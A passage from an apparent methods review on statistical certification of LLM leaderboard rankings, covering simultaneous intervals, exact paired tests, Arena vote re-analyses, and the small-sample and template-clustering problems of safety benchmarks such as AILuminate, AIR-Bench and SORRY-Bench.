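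These figures are not comparable with those of Al Mohamad and colleagues. Neuhof and Benjamini report the average share of models whose ranges are correct, and they apply Holm's correction to one model at a time, so their 98% is not evidence that all the ranges in a table are correct at once. They also count a tied model as covered only if its range includes every rank that the tie allows. This is stricter than certification requires, because a range that omits some of those ranks leads to a false certificate only if the whole range is on the wrong side of the boundary between places K and K+1.

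Both studies support using intervals for gaps rather than resampled ranks, and the coverage failures are too large to depend on details of the design. But the studies tested Tukey's and Holm's corrections, not the multiplier bootstrap. They also used normally distributed data, whereas safety verdicts take only two values, one of which may be rare.

### Small shares and exact tests

The simulations closest to the case of rare failures are of political polls. In *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) ranked parties by share of support when each respondent names one party. They modelled their main simulation on a survey of 234 people in Greater Melbourne, where seven response groups had shares of 37.2, 32.1, 17.9, 9.0, 2.6, 0.9 and 0.4%. They varied the sample size from half to twice the original and moved the shares in steps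 towards equality.

Their preferred method uses an exact test. If two parties are equally popular, each respondent who names one of them is equally likely to name either, so the number who name the first party is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Holm's correction then combines the tests for all pairs. The method guarantees coverage at any sample size, however small the shares.

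The exact method usually gave narrower rank ranges than the bootstrap, although exact tests often produce wider intervals than approximate ones. With the original shares and sample size, the exact range for the fourth-placed group averaged less than a third of the length of the bootstrap ranges, counting a single-rank range as length zero. With twice the sample, it averaged less than a quarter. Where the bootstrap ranges were narrower, the difference was usually below 0.1 ranks and never exceeded 0.3. The exact method's coverage never fell below 95%, while a plain rank bootstrap's coverage for the last-placed group fell as low as 59.5%.

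Part of the bootstrap's trouble arises because one version recomputes the standard error in every resample. The two smallest groups in the survey had two supporters and one, so about 5% of resamples of the 234 respondents contain no supporter of either group. In those resamples, this version divides a nonzero error by zero. The 95% critical value then becomes infinite, and the rank range covers every place. The problem went away when Bazylik and colleagues merged the smallest groups or lowered the confidence level to 90%.

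The multiplier bootstrap described earlier does not have this fault, because it keeps the original standard errors fixed.

In a second design, Bazylik and colleagues gave two parties 1% support each and a third party the rest. With 20 respondents or fewer, the bootstrap intervals jointly covered the true gaps less than 40% of the time, yet the rank ranges built from them were correct at least 95% of the time. In a sample of 20, there is a 67% chance that nobody names either small party. The third party then appears to have 100% support, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval for its lead contains only one value, 100 percentage points. This interval misses the true lead of 97 points but still correctly puts the third party ahead. Simulations of safety rankings should therefore count wrong signs and false certificates directly, since coverage of the gaps can be a poor indicator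 of how often they occur.

Each poll respondent names only one party, whereas several models can fail the same prompt. For any single pair of models, though, the exact test for poll data is the same as the one described earlier for discordant prompts. If the prompts can be treated as independent draws, an analyst can therefore use this test with Bonferroni's or Holm's correction to rank models with a guarantee that holds even in a category with few prompts.

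### Rare failures, few prompts, uneven sampling and the wrong number of factors

None of these simulations applies the multiplier bootstrap to shared prompts with rare failures. For a single pair of models, the error rate can be calculated exactly, without simulation. If two equally safe models have four discordant prompts (prompts on which only one of them fails), all four favour the same model with probability 12.5%. The estimated gap is then about two standard errors, so a pointwise interval excludes zero and one model is wrongly ranked as safer. The probability of this error is zero with three discordant prompts, 6.3% with five and 1.6% with seven. The error rate of a nominal 5% test therefore varies widely when the number of discordant prompts changes by only a few.

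False declarations are less of a risk in a large family of comparisons. At a critical value of 4.39, declaring a gap takes about 20 discordant prompts that all favour the same model, which is similar to what the exact test requires. When failures are rare, the procedure would therefore mostly leave models unresolved rather than declare false gaps.

This calculation doesn't cover the bootstrap's own critical value. When each model fails on only two to five prompts, the same few prompts determine many of the gaps and the correlations between them. The bootstrap could then underestimate how many separate chances of error the table contains and set its critical value too low. Testing this would require simulating tables with realistic unsafe rates and failures that overlap between models, perhaps with 11 models and 164 prompts as in the child-safety category described earlier.

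For pooled votes, the main gaps in the simulations are uneven sampling and the number of factors. Li and colleagues simulated only equal sampling, although their theory allows moderate imbalance. If one category receives a tenth as many votes as the others, the pooled fit has to estimate that category's scores largely from the factors it shares with the others. The scores then depend most on the low-rank assumption in the category with the fewest votes to check it.

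Li and colleagues also do not report a simulation in which the fitted number of factors is wrong. Suppose that omitting a factor shifts an estimated gap by 0.3. With 16,000 votes and a standard error of 0.6, the shift is half a standard error and would rarely cause a false certificate. With a hundred times as many votes, the standard error would fall to 0.06 and the shift would be five standard errors, so the interval would almost always miss the true gap. If the true gap were small and in the opposite direction, the method could certify the wrong sign. A simulation with few votes could therefore fail to reveal the effect of misspecification, and a proper test would have to vary the number of factors and the number of votes together.

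## Re-analysis of real leaderboards: which top-K claims survive

Real leaderboards have features the simulations leave out, such as closely matched models, uneven voting and categories that may not fit a low-rank table. Li and colleagues tested their method on the 81,150 Arena votes described earlier. These votes cover ten categories and the 30 models compared most often in a public dataset of about 140,000 votes.

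Nobody knows the true ranking behind these votes, so Li and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry-Luce model separately in each category, using all the votes, and treated the resulting scores as the truth. They gave the pooled method three factors because the three largest singular values of the table of these scores account for more than 94% of its energy, normally defined as the sum of the squared singular values. They then ran the pooled method and the separate fits on random subsets of the votes.

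### Top-K errors and certificates on Arena

The first comparison uses only the estimated rankings, without intervals. It measures errors as in the simulation, but against the reference top K instead of the true top K.

| Votes used | K = 5, pooled | K = 5, separate | K = 10, pooled | K = 10, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% | 41% | 48% |
| 4,057 | 46% | 53% | 31% | 38% |
| 8,115 | 36% | 43% | 25% | 30% |
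| 16,230 | 29% | 33% | 21% | 23% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% | 14% | 13% |

Picking models at random would give errors of 83% and 67%. When votes are scarce, pooling helps about as much as collecting 1.6 times as many votes, well below the factor of four in the simulation. With half the votes, the separate fits do slightly better than pooling, but their top five in each category still typically includes about one model from outside the reference top five.

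Li and colleagues tested whether each method could certify Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranks in the top three in every category, as a top-10 model. In mathematics, where its reference rank is first, the pooled method certified it in 22% of trials with a fifth of the votes, and the separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods certified it every time, and the separate fits gave a narrower rank range, 6.1 ranks compared with 7.4.

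The harder test used a single critical value for Gemini's 290 gaps across all ten categories.

| Share of votes used | Resolved, pooled | Resolved, separate | Average width, pooled | Average width, separate | Coverage per category, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 | 99.8% |
| 30% | 43% | 12% | 12.7 | 19.6 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 | 98.4% |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 | 95.8% |

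With all the votes, the pooled method resolved Gemini's status in 87% of cases, or about 8.7 of the ten categories, compared with 61%, or about 6.1 categories, for the separate fits. Part of the difference comes from the platform's "analytical" category, where the separate fits never certified Gemini at any sample size, while the pooled method certified it in every trial with all the votes.

### Problems with the reference ranking

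The reference gives the separate fits an advantage. A separate fit to the original votes reproduces the reference scores exactly, so every interval is centred on the value it is supposed to contain. Its 100% coverage at full sample is therefore not evidence of accuracy. The problem is milder for subsets, but they still share votes with the reference. When half the votes are drawn without replacement, the subset's estimates typically differ from the reference by only 71% as much as they differ from the truth, which makes the coverage figures look better than they should.

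The pooled method has no such built-in agreement with the reference, and its coverage falls from 99.8% to 95.8% as votes accumulate. Three factors may be too few, in which case the intervals would shrink around slightly wrong values. But coverage could also fall if the low-rank assumption were exactly right, because the separate fits would contain sampling error that pooling removes. A pooled interval could then miss the reference while containing the true value. Such misses become common when pooling cuts the variance of an estimated gap by more than half.

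The 94% figure is consistent with either explanation. If votes are spread evenly, each model has about 540 votes per category, and each reference score has a standard error of about 0.09. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, random error alone would put about 5% of the table's energy outside the three largest factors. The observed energy outside those factors could therefore be almost all noise, or it could include a real difference that affects one category. An independent set of votes would help distinguish the two.

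As in the simulation, the coverage figures are averages over categories, so they don't measure how often all ten ranges are right together. At 95.8% coverage, a trial contains an average of 0.42 wrong ranges. The share of trials with at least one wrong range would be about 4% if errors always occurred in all ten categories together, about 35% if they were independent, and about 42% if no trial contained more than one. The last case would arise if one category fitted the shared factors badly and accounted for all the misses. The permitted rate is 5%, so the published average could come from a method that meets the limit or one that far exceeds it.

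Using all the votes leaves only one dataset. Unless the trials resample it, they can differ only in how the algorithm splits the votes and which multipliers it draws, so 95.8% does not estimate performance on new votes.

A wrong rank range does not always produce a wrong certificate, and certifying a top-three model as top-10 is fairly easy because the model is at least seven places from the boundary. Li and colleagues do not report such a test for models near tenth place, where a small error is most likely to produce a false certificate. They also do not report certificates for all 30 models at once, which would involve 4,350 gaps. The critical value for Gemini's 290 gaps also assumes that the analyst chose Gemini before seeing the results.

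### What the correction changes

The Arena tables compare pooled with separate estimates, and both sets of intervals already include a correction for multiple gaps, so the tables don't show how many claims the correction removes. By a rough calculation, with about 540 votes per model and category, the gap between two evenly matched models has a standard error of about 0.12 in a separate fit. A pointwise interval establishes their order once the estimated gap reaches 0.24, which corresponds to winning 56% of votes. With Bonferroni's correction for the full table, the gap has to reach 0.53, or 63% of votes. On the overall Arena list of 45 models cited earlier, the first and last models differ by only about 1.4.

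Kotawala compared models directly on benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. One dataset covers five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving 40 pairwise comparisons. The other covers the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Here Kotawala compared each model with the next one down. Kotawala counts a gap as unresolved if the benchmark is too small to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, an observed gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors to count as resolved, which is stricter than ordinary significance.

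| Analysis | Unresolved pairs, Open LLM Leaderboard (of 40) | Unresolved pairs, MMLU-Pro (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11 | 4 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 14 | 4 |
| Limits that allow repeated checking | 14 | 5 |
| Questions grouped by subject | not calculated | 6 |

The correction removes only three claims from the Open LLM Leaderboard and none from the second dataset, because most gaps are either too small to resolve even without it or large enough to remain resolved with it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, every pair within two percentage points is unresolved either way. Among the ten pairs two to five points apart, the correction raises the number unresolved from four to six. Among the 23 pairs more than five points apart, it makes only one unresolved.

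The correction for MMLU-Pro covers only the nine neighbouring pairs, but a full ranking involves 45. Kotawala notes that the four unresolved pairs stay unresolved under the larger correction, but by Kotawala's figures a fifth pair would become unresolved as well. Resolving the gap between the fifth- and sixth-place models takes 5,786 questions without a correction and about 12,400 with a correction for all 45 pairs, slightly more than the benchmark has.

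Grouping the questions by subject affects some pairs much more than correcting for multiple comparisons does. The models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 432 questions to detect if the questions were independent. But the lead comes mostly from particular subjects, so questions within a subject don't provide independent evidence of it. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, a factor of 31.5, compared with a factor of 2.14 for correcting for 45 pairs.

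These figures also determine which top-K claims are plausible. For K = 3, the third model leads the fourth by only 0.1 points, and the two give the same result on nearly every question. This lead is about 1.7 standard errors, so even a pointwise interval for the difference includes zero. For K = 4, the fourth model leads the fifth by almost 15 standard errors if the questions are independent. Allowing for clustering by subject reduces this to about 2.6, which is enough for a single comparison but below the Bonferroni threshold of 3.26 for all 45. An institute could therefore certify that the fourth model beats the fifth on similar questions from the same subjects, but not on a new selection of subjects.

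The size of the cluster effect depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Kotawala found five unresolved pairs after splitting each subject in half and nine after grouping questions by difficulty. Random groups brought the count back to four, as expected. The estimates of clustering are imprecise because there are only 14 subjects, but resampling the subjects gave five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9% of cases.

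### Few questions per subject

Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked their 15 models separately in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They set aside 27 subjects, almost half, as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could still rank in the top three. In other subjects, such as clinical knowledge, the models fell into distinct groups.

The sample size explains much of this. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their results correlate at 0.5. With 100 questions per subject, as in this study, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A lead must then be about 9 points to be significant under a pointwise interval, or about 16 with a Bonferroni correction for all 105 pairs in one subject. Few models near the top of a leaderboard are that far apart.

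Most of the published rank ranges in this study correct only for the comparisons between one model and its rivals. Neuhof and Benjamini also computed wider ranges that hold simultaneously for all 15 models within a subject, but none that hold simultaneously across all subjects. Before producing an overall ranking, they removed the uninformative subjects, using 30% of the 5% error allowance for this selection and the rest for the ranking. A safety institute could likewise remove categories in which all models perform alike, but it could then make no claims about those categories.

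### Is the top model really the best?

For K = 1, *The Leaderboard Lottery* repeatedly resampled the prompts in benchmark data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Depending on the test, the reported winner was the best model in the population only 0 to 58% of the time. Low figures are expected when models are nearly tied. With ten almost equal models, for example, the best one comes first in about a tenth of studies. A low figure means that first place is weak evidence that the reported winner is better than its close rivals, not that the winner is a bad model.

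The same study then applied multiple comparisons with the best, and the 95% sets of possible winners contained between 8 and 35 models. Simultaneous intervals for the full ranking, which need more data, would usually leave at least as many possible winners.

Some leaderboards support a single winner, but the result can depend on the statistical correction used. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) analysed Chatbot Arena when ChatGPT-4o was first. With a standard union bound, which corrects for all the candidates as Bonferroni does, more than one model could have been the best. On the same data, a sharper method called the zoom correction identified a single best model by Bradley-Terry score.

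Other first places depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the matches can change the leader, which would be two or three votes in a dataset the size of the one Li and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues choose the votes whose removal changes the ranking most, so the result is not an error rate. However, a lead that disappears when a few votes out of thousands are removed must be a small fraction of its standard error, and simultaneous intervals would not separate the leader from the runner-up.

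### Rankings for particular kinds of prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues analysed ten models from the same Arena dataset of 140,000 votes. They let each model's score depend on ten tags that describe the prompt, such as mathematics, creativity or technical accuracy, and then estimated the rankings for prompts with only one tag, which gives 100 combinations of model and tag. Applying the certificate rule for K = 3 to their published rank ranges gives the following result.

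| Verdict for K = 3 | Combinations of model and tag |
|---|---|
| In the top 3 | 2 |
| Not in the top 3 | 28 |
| Unresolved | 70 |

Grok-4 has both certified top-three memberships, one for creativity and one for specificity. The data therefore support naming a model for two of the 30 top-three places across the ten tags. Exclusions are more common because they require showing only that three models are better, while membership requires showing that seven are worse.

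These counts are optimistic for a public table because each range corrects only for one model's nine rivals under one tag, where the Bonferroni critical value would be 2.77. Covering all 450 gaps would raise that value to 3.87 and make the intervals about 40% wider. New models or tags would need more votes or larger gaps to get better ranges than these.

Some of the uncertainty may arise because real prompts usually have several tags, so the statistical model has to extrapolate to single-tag prompts, such as one that is complex but has no other listed property. The ranges were narrower for a realistic combination of six tags that describes complex coding, where Qwen-Max ranked between first and third and Grok-4 was last. A single overall ranking would hide that this order reversed for creative prompts, where Grok-4 was first and Qwen-Max ranked between fourth and tenth.

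In a smaller analysis of five older models, Avelar Menendez and colleagues corrected for comparisons between all pairs and let the scores depend on prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 130 tokens (pieces of words), the rank ranges put GPT-4-1106 first and GPT-4-0613 second, which certifies both top-two places. From 470 tokens, neither model is certified as top-two. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have any rank from first to fifth. The ranges hold jointly for all five models at a given length, but not for all lengths at once. A certificate for a whole category depends on the mix of prompts in it and may not apply to a user whose prompts are much longer than average.

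### How Arena calculates its ranks

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, derives its rank spread from each model's own confidence interval. In announcing the change, the platform said that the scores and intervals stayed the same, and it didn't mention a correction for multiple comparisons. The example that accompanies its published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, uses 95% intervals with no further adjustment. The published rank spreads therefore appear to use pointwise intervals.

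Requiring that two intervals not overlap provides some accidental protection, but the effective critical value of about 2.8 is below the 3.75 needed for all the ranks among 30 models. The spreads therefore don't have a joint 95% guarantee.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which discards information. In the commuting-zone example, Trenton's range of 2–4 and Albany's range of 4–5 overlap at fourth place, yet the data established that Trenton ranks above Albany.

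The platform's earlier reluctance to correct its ranks may be partly due to the method it tried. In their analysis of 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues used a chi-square region, which covers every weighted combination of the scores. They don't give the interval widths as numbers, but for 30 models this kind of region would make each interval about 3.3 times as wide as a pointwise one. Bonferroni's correction for the 30 scores would make it only 1.6 times as wide. A ranking doesn't need the chi-square region's extra coverage, so the corrected intervals would be about twice as wide as necessary.

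### Uneven sampling and private testing

All of these intervals depend on how the votes were collected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that the platform's confidence intervals are reliable only if the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model hold. It also found that the platform shows visitors proprietary models more often than open-weight models and removes fewer proprietary models. It estimates that two providers received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data.

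Unequal sampling affects which models get certificates, even though it does not by itself bias the scores if the statistical model is right. Suppose a model has a quarter of the votes of its rivals. In the calculation above, the standard error of its gaps would rise from 0.12 to about 0.19, and the gap needed for the full table would rise from 0.53 to about 0.84. Its rivals can also lose certificates. In a field of 30, a top-10 certificate requires showing that 20 models are worse, and a weak model with few votes may not count towards the 20. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* can reweight models with fewer votes, which can change their influence on the fit but can't supply the missing information.

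Some of the imbalance is deliberate. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs according to how much another vote would narrow the intervals. In their test, random selection needed 5% more votes to estimate the scores equally well. But under this rule the sampling probabilities depend on earlier votes, which the theory of Li and colleagues doesn't allow.

Private testing is harder to correct for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 private variants before it released a model that took second place. If 27 variants were equally good and had independent errors, the best observed score would overstate the true score by about two standard errors. The bootstrap can't account for this when the other 26 variants are missing from the table. Scoring the model only on votes cast after it was selected would remove the bias.

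LMArena disputes parts of the study. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, not the study's 8.8%, because the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. This correction doesn't change the statistical effect of unequal votes or of publishing only the best of several variants.

### Applying these results to safety data

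The benchmark studies resemble safety testing more than the Arena study does, because all the models answer the same questions and each answer is right or wrong. The effects of clustering and selection should therefore also apply to safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark with many prompts from a few templates may provide much less independent evidence than one with the same number of unrelated prompts. A developer that tests several versions on a public benchmark and reports the best one creates the same bias as private testing on Arena.

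A safety benchmark can resolve a two-point gap with fewer prompts than a knowledge test, because rare outcomes vary less. With a correlation of 0.3, an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single comparison takes about 6,500 questions for accuracies of 60% and 62%, and about 1,070 prompts for unsafe rates of 3% and 5%. But leading models may differ by only a fraction of a point in their unsafe rates, and the normal approximation is less reliable when failures are rare.

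Arena votes provide even less direct evidence about safety. Chiang and colleagues report that an automated filter flagged only 3% of user requests as unsafe, so few votes concern the prompts that a safety benchmark would use. On those prompts, a visitor who wants harmful instructions may prefer the model that supplies them, so a higher preference score could mean a higher rate of unsafe responses. The gain from pooling is also uncertain. General ability may raise a model's scores in mathematics, coding and writing together, but how often a model refuses requests about weapons may not predict how it responds to a user who mentions self-harm.

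## Safety benchmark data: few prompts, rare failures and repeated templates

Many safety benchmarks spread a modest number of prompts over many categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has the largest categories, with 1,000 official prompts for each of 12 hazards. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten prompts for each of 44 categories. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful requests in seven categories, and 400 of the requests are text only. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) generated 25 prompts for each of ten policies, then dropped 24 of the 250 because the automated judge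 scored them inconsistently.

| Source | Categories | Prompts per category | Models | Rate across models | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues | 12 | 1,000 | varies | published online and updated | official prompts confidential |
| AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues | 314 | about 18 | 22 | 11–85% not refused | prompts, responses and grades |
| SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues | 44 | 10 | 56 | under 10% to over 50% fulfilled | prompts and code |
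| HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues | 7 | about 57 (text) | 33 | depends on the attack | requests and code |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 4 | 600, shared | 6 | 8–20% harmful | prompts, responses and labels |
| Contreras | 10 | 20–25 | 20 | 14–48% unsafe | prompts withheld |

The rates are not comparable between rows because Zeng and colleagues count every response that is not a refusal, including ambiguous ones, while Xie and colleagues count only responses that give real help with the request. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the 2024 benchmarks, so those rates don't describe current systems.

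The multiplier bootstrap requires a record of which prompts each model failed, which a table of rates doesn't include. It doesn't use the text of the prompts, so benchmark owners could publish this record and still keep the prompts secret to prevent developers from training models on them. The record would be a grid of verdicts with one row per prompt and one column per model, plus a label for prompts that come from the same template.

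### Models that never fail

Twelve of the 20 models that Contreras tested had no unsafe responses in the misinformation category, which kept 22 prompts. Those twelve models form 66 pairs, and the difference within each pair is zero on every prompt. The influence values and the estimated standard error are therefore also zero, so the bootstrap divides zero by zero, and the interval for the gap runs from zero to zero.

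The comparison between these two models should be reported as "unresolved", because a model with no failures on 22 prompts could have a true unsafe rate as high as 15%, by the exact 95% interval for a single rate. A program could wrongly report the interval for the difference as proof that the models are equally safe. That interval would even lie inside a margin of two percentage points, if the analyst had set one for trivial differences.

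This problem is common in small categories. Xie and colleagues found that in 41 of their 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten prompts. Zero failures on ten prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

The ordinary bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when a model makes no errors. Every resample of the model's results also contains no errors, so the interval has zero width however many prompts there are. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used this method on ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. Young nevertheless wrote that it gives robust intervals even for accuracies near 0 or 1.

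The standard error is also zero in the opposite case, when one model refuses all ten prompts in a category and another complies with all ten, because the paired difference is 1 every time. The interval then has zero width and excludes zero whatever the critical value. An exact test gives p = 0.002, which is strong evidence for a single comparison but not enough when one model is compared with 55 others.

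### A few failures that look decisive

The method can also go wrong when the standard error is small but not zero. Suppose that two models answer $n$ prompts, that $k$ of these are discordant, and that the same model fails on all $k$. The estimated gap is $k/n$. The squared influence values add up to $k-k^2/n$, so the gap divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k-k^2/n}}.$$

Suppose two models are tested on the same ten prompts, and one model fails five that the other passes, with no differences on the rest. The gap between their failure rates is then 3.16 bootstrap standard errors. This exceeds 3.13, the Bonferroni critical value for comparing one model with 29 rivals at the 5% level, so the analyst would conclude that the first model fails more often. But an exact test on the same data gives p = 0.0625, which isn't significant even for a single comparison.

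The next table gives the smallest number of discordant prompts, all favouring the same model, that each test needs.

| Prompts in the category | 29 gaps, normal approximation | 29 gaps, exact test | 4,350 gaps, normal approximation | 4,350 gaps, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | impossible | 7 | impossible |
| 25 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 18 |
| 100 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 18 |

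The normal approximation is far too lenient at 10 and 25 prompts and close to the exact test at 100 or more. In small categories, the error comes from the term $k^2/n$, which appears because each influence value subtracts the estimated gap. When half the prompts are discordant and all favor the same model, that subtraction removes half the variance. Under the assumption that the models are equally safe, the gap is zero and nothing is subtracted. The statistic is then $\sqrt{k}$ when all $k$ discordant prompts favor the same model, or 2.24 for five such prompts. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses this version, which is the better normal approximation for deciding the sign of a gap.

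The misinformation category shows the difference on real data. The worst model there failed five of 22 prompts (77.3% safe). The gap between it and a model that never failed is 2.5 standard errors, so a pointwise interval would exclude zero, but the exact test again gives p = 0.0625. No other pair has a smaller p-value, so the exact test can't establish the order of any two of the 20 models, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

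More prompts don't help much if failures are rare enough. Two models that each fail on 2% of 100 prompts can differ on at most four of them, but a single exact test needs at least six differing prompts to detect a difference. The test can't separate these models from each other or from a model that never fails.

AILuminate (Ghosh et al.) gives its top grade, "Excellent", when at most 0.1% of responses violate the policy, which allows one violation among a hazard's 1,000 prompts. Two models with this grade have at most two discordant prompts, which is always too few to rank them. The grade is also uncertain, because a model with no violations on 1,000 prompts could have a true violation rate of almost 0.4%.

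The next grade down, "Very Good", has a similar weakness. It goes to models with at most half as many violations as a reference system. If the reference violated the policy on ten of 1,000 prompts, a model with five violations would get this grade. In the most favourable case, the reference also failed on all five of those prompts. That leaves five discordant prompts, and p is again 0.0625.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper against using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even a few hundred can be too few for estimating the gap between two models when there are few prompts on which one model passes and the other fails.

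### Exact tests and more prompts

The simplest remedy is to replace the bootstrap with an exact paired test for every gap and apply Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. This requires little extra data unless several categories share the same prompts, as they do in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*.

An exact test also shows when a category has too few prompts to support the sign of every gap between models. With ten prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/512, which is low enough for a family of at most 25 comparisons. Seven models have 21 pairs and eight have 28, so ten prompts cannot support all the signs for more than seven models. Xie and colleagues compare 56 models. Young compares ten guardrail models and has several categories with ten prompts, but each of the 45 pairs would need at least 11 discordant prompts.

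This calculation uses only the numbers of prompts, models and categories, so an analyst can do it before running any model. There is little reason not to, since it identifies the categories that could never produce a result.

Adding prompts works, but safe models require many more of them. Suppose one model never fails and its rival fails at a rate $r$. The full table of 30 models in ten categories requires 18 discordant prompts, and an 80% chance of getting that many takes about $21.4/r$ prompts per category. That is about 1,070 prompts if the rival fails 2% of the time and 2,140 if it fails 1% of the time. At 0.1%, it is 21,400 prompts per category, or 6.4 million responses for the whole table. These figures are the best case, because any prompt on which only the safer model fails counts against the conclusion that it is safer.

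A benchmark owner can reduce the number of prompts needed by writing harder ones, which more models fail. The certificates then apply to the population of harder prompts, and a model that ranks well on those may not rank well on ordinary harmful requests.

### Prompts that share a template

The calculations so far treat each prompt as independent, but benchmark writers often make many prompts from a few originals. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, human experts and language models wrote five to ten base prompts per category. GPT-4o then rewrote them in an uncommon dialect and with an appeal to authority. The total of 5,694 prompts is consistent with three versions of 1,898 base prompts, or about six base prompts per category. Xie and colleagues made 20 further versions of each of their 440 prompts, including misspellings, translations and ciphers. Each category therefore has 210 prompts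 but only ten original requests.

A model that fails on one version of a request is more likely to fail on the others. If each original has $m$ versions and the correlation between outcomes within an original is $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 210 prompts in an expanded SORRY-Bench category are worth about 19 independent prompts, and the 18 prompts in an average AIR-Bench category are worth nine.

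In the multiplier bootstrap, versions of an original should share a multiplier, like the wordings of a question in the MMLU example. For a cluster $g$ of prompts with the same original and its multiplier $\xi_g$, the formulas become

$$\hat\Phi_{gj}=\sum_{i\in g}\hat\phi_{ij},\qquad \widehat{se}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\hat\Phi_{gj}^2},\qquad Z_j^*=\frac{1}{n\,\widehat{se}_j}\sum_g\xi_g\,\hat\Phi_{gj}.$$

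The estimated gap and the rest of the procedure stay the same.

For example, a category might have six original prompts in three versions each. Model X is safe on all 18 prompts, while model Y fails on all three versions of three originals. If the analyst treats the prompts as independent, the gap between the models is 4.2 standard errors, enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for all pairs of 30 models in one category. With one multiplier per original, the gap is 2.4 standard errors. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because with six clusters the formula has the small-sample fault described above. An exact test on the three originals where the models differ gives p = 0.25.

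The exact test needs an extra assumption when it is applied to clusters. With single prompts, two models with equal unsafe rates are equally likely to be the one that fails on a discordant prompt. Equal average rates don't guarantee this symmetry for clusters, because one model might fail on all versions of a few original prompts while the other fails on one version of many. The test is exact if swapping the two models' names would leave the distribution of results unchanged, which is a stronger condition than equal rates.

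*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced many AI researchers to clustered standard errors, which it recommends when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On some popular benchmarks, clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, six models answered the same 600 prompts, and an automated grader judged 5.9% of the 3,600 responses more harmful than the prompt. A bootstrap that kept the six responses to each prompt together gave a 95% interval of 4.5% to 7.4%. This is almost twice as wide as the interval from treating the responses as independent, so the 3,600 responses estimate the rate about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would. This clustering affects a rate averaged over models. A comparison of two models already accounts for the shared prompts if it uses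 the difference between their results on each prompt.

Analysts can cluster prompts only if they know which ones belong together. For AILuminate, MLCommons has this information because it required suppliers to submit the template whenever they generated prompts from a seed. Ghosh and colleagues say a benchmark can fail through "prompt perturbation bulking", which means inflating it with small changes to the same prompts. One remedy they list is to state the sample size as the number of original prompts and templates.

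### Asking the same prompt several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe response once and an unsafe one the next time. Repeating each prompt reduces this source of error but not the error from the choice of prompts. If the two contribute equally to the variance of a paired difference, running every prompt three times reduces the total variance by a third, the same reduction as running 50% more prompts once each. Repeated runs of a prompt therefore share a multiplier, as versions of a prompt do.

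*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) shows what happens when an analysis leaves this out. The study tested six models that can use software tools, such as database queries, and counted how often each model attempted a forbidden action. The test had seven jailbreak scenarios in each of six categories, with two wordings and three runs of each. The main analysis compared three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request): one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use.

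Of the 18 comparisons, 16 remained significant after Bonferroni correction. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their test ignores the correlation among the three runs, which makes its standard errors too small. When they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 results held.

That check accounts for repeated runs but not for there being only 42 scenarios. In the worst case, a model's responses to a scenario under one system prompt would all agree, leaving 42 independent observations per model and system prompt. At the published rates, an unpaired test would then confirm the benefit of the safety prompt for three of the six models (GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). The truth probably lies between the two analyses, and pairing the scenarios across system prompts would recover some precision.

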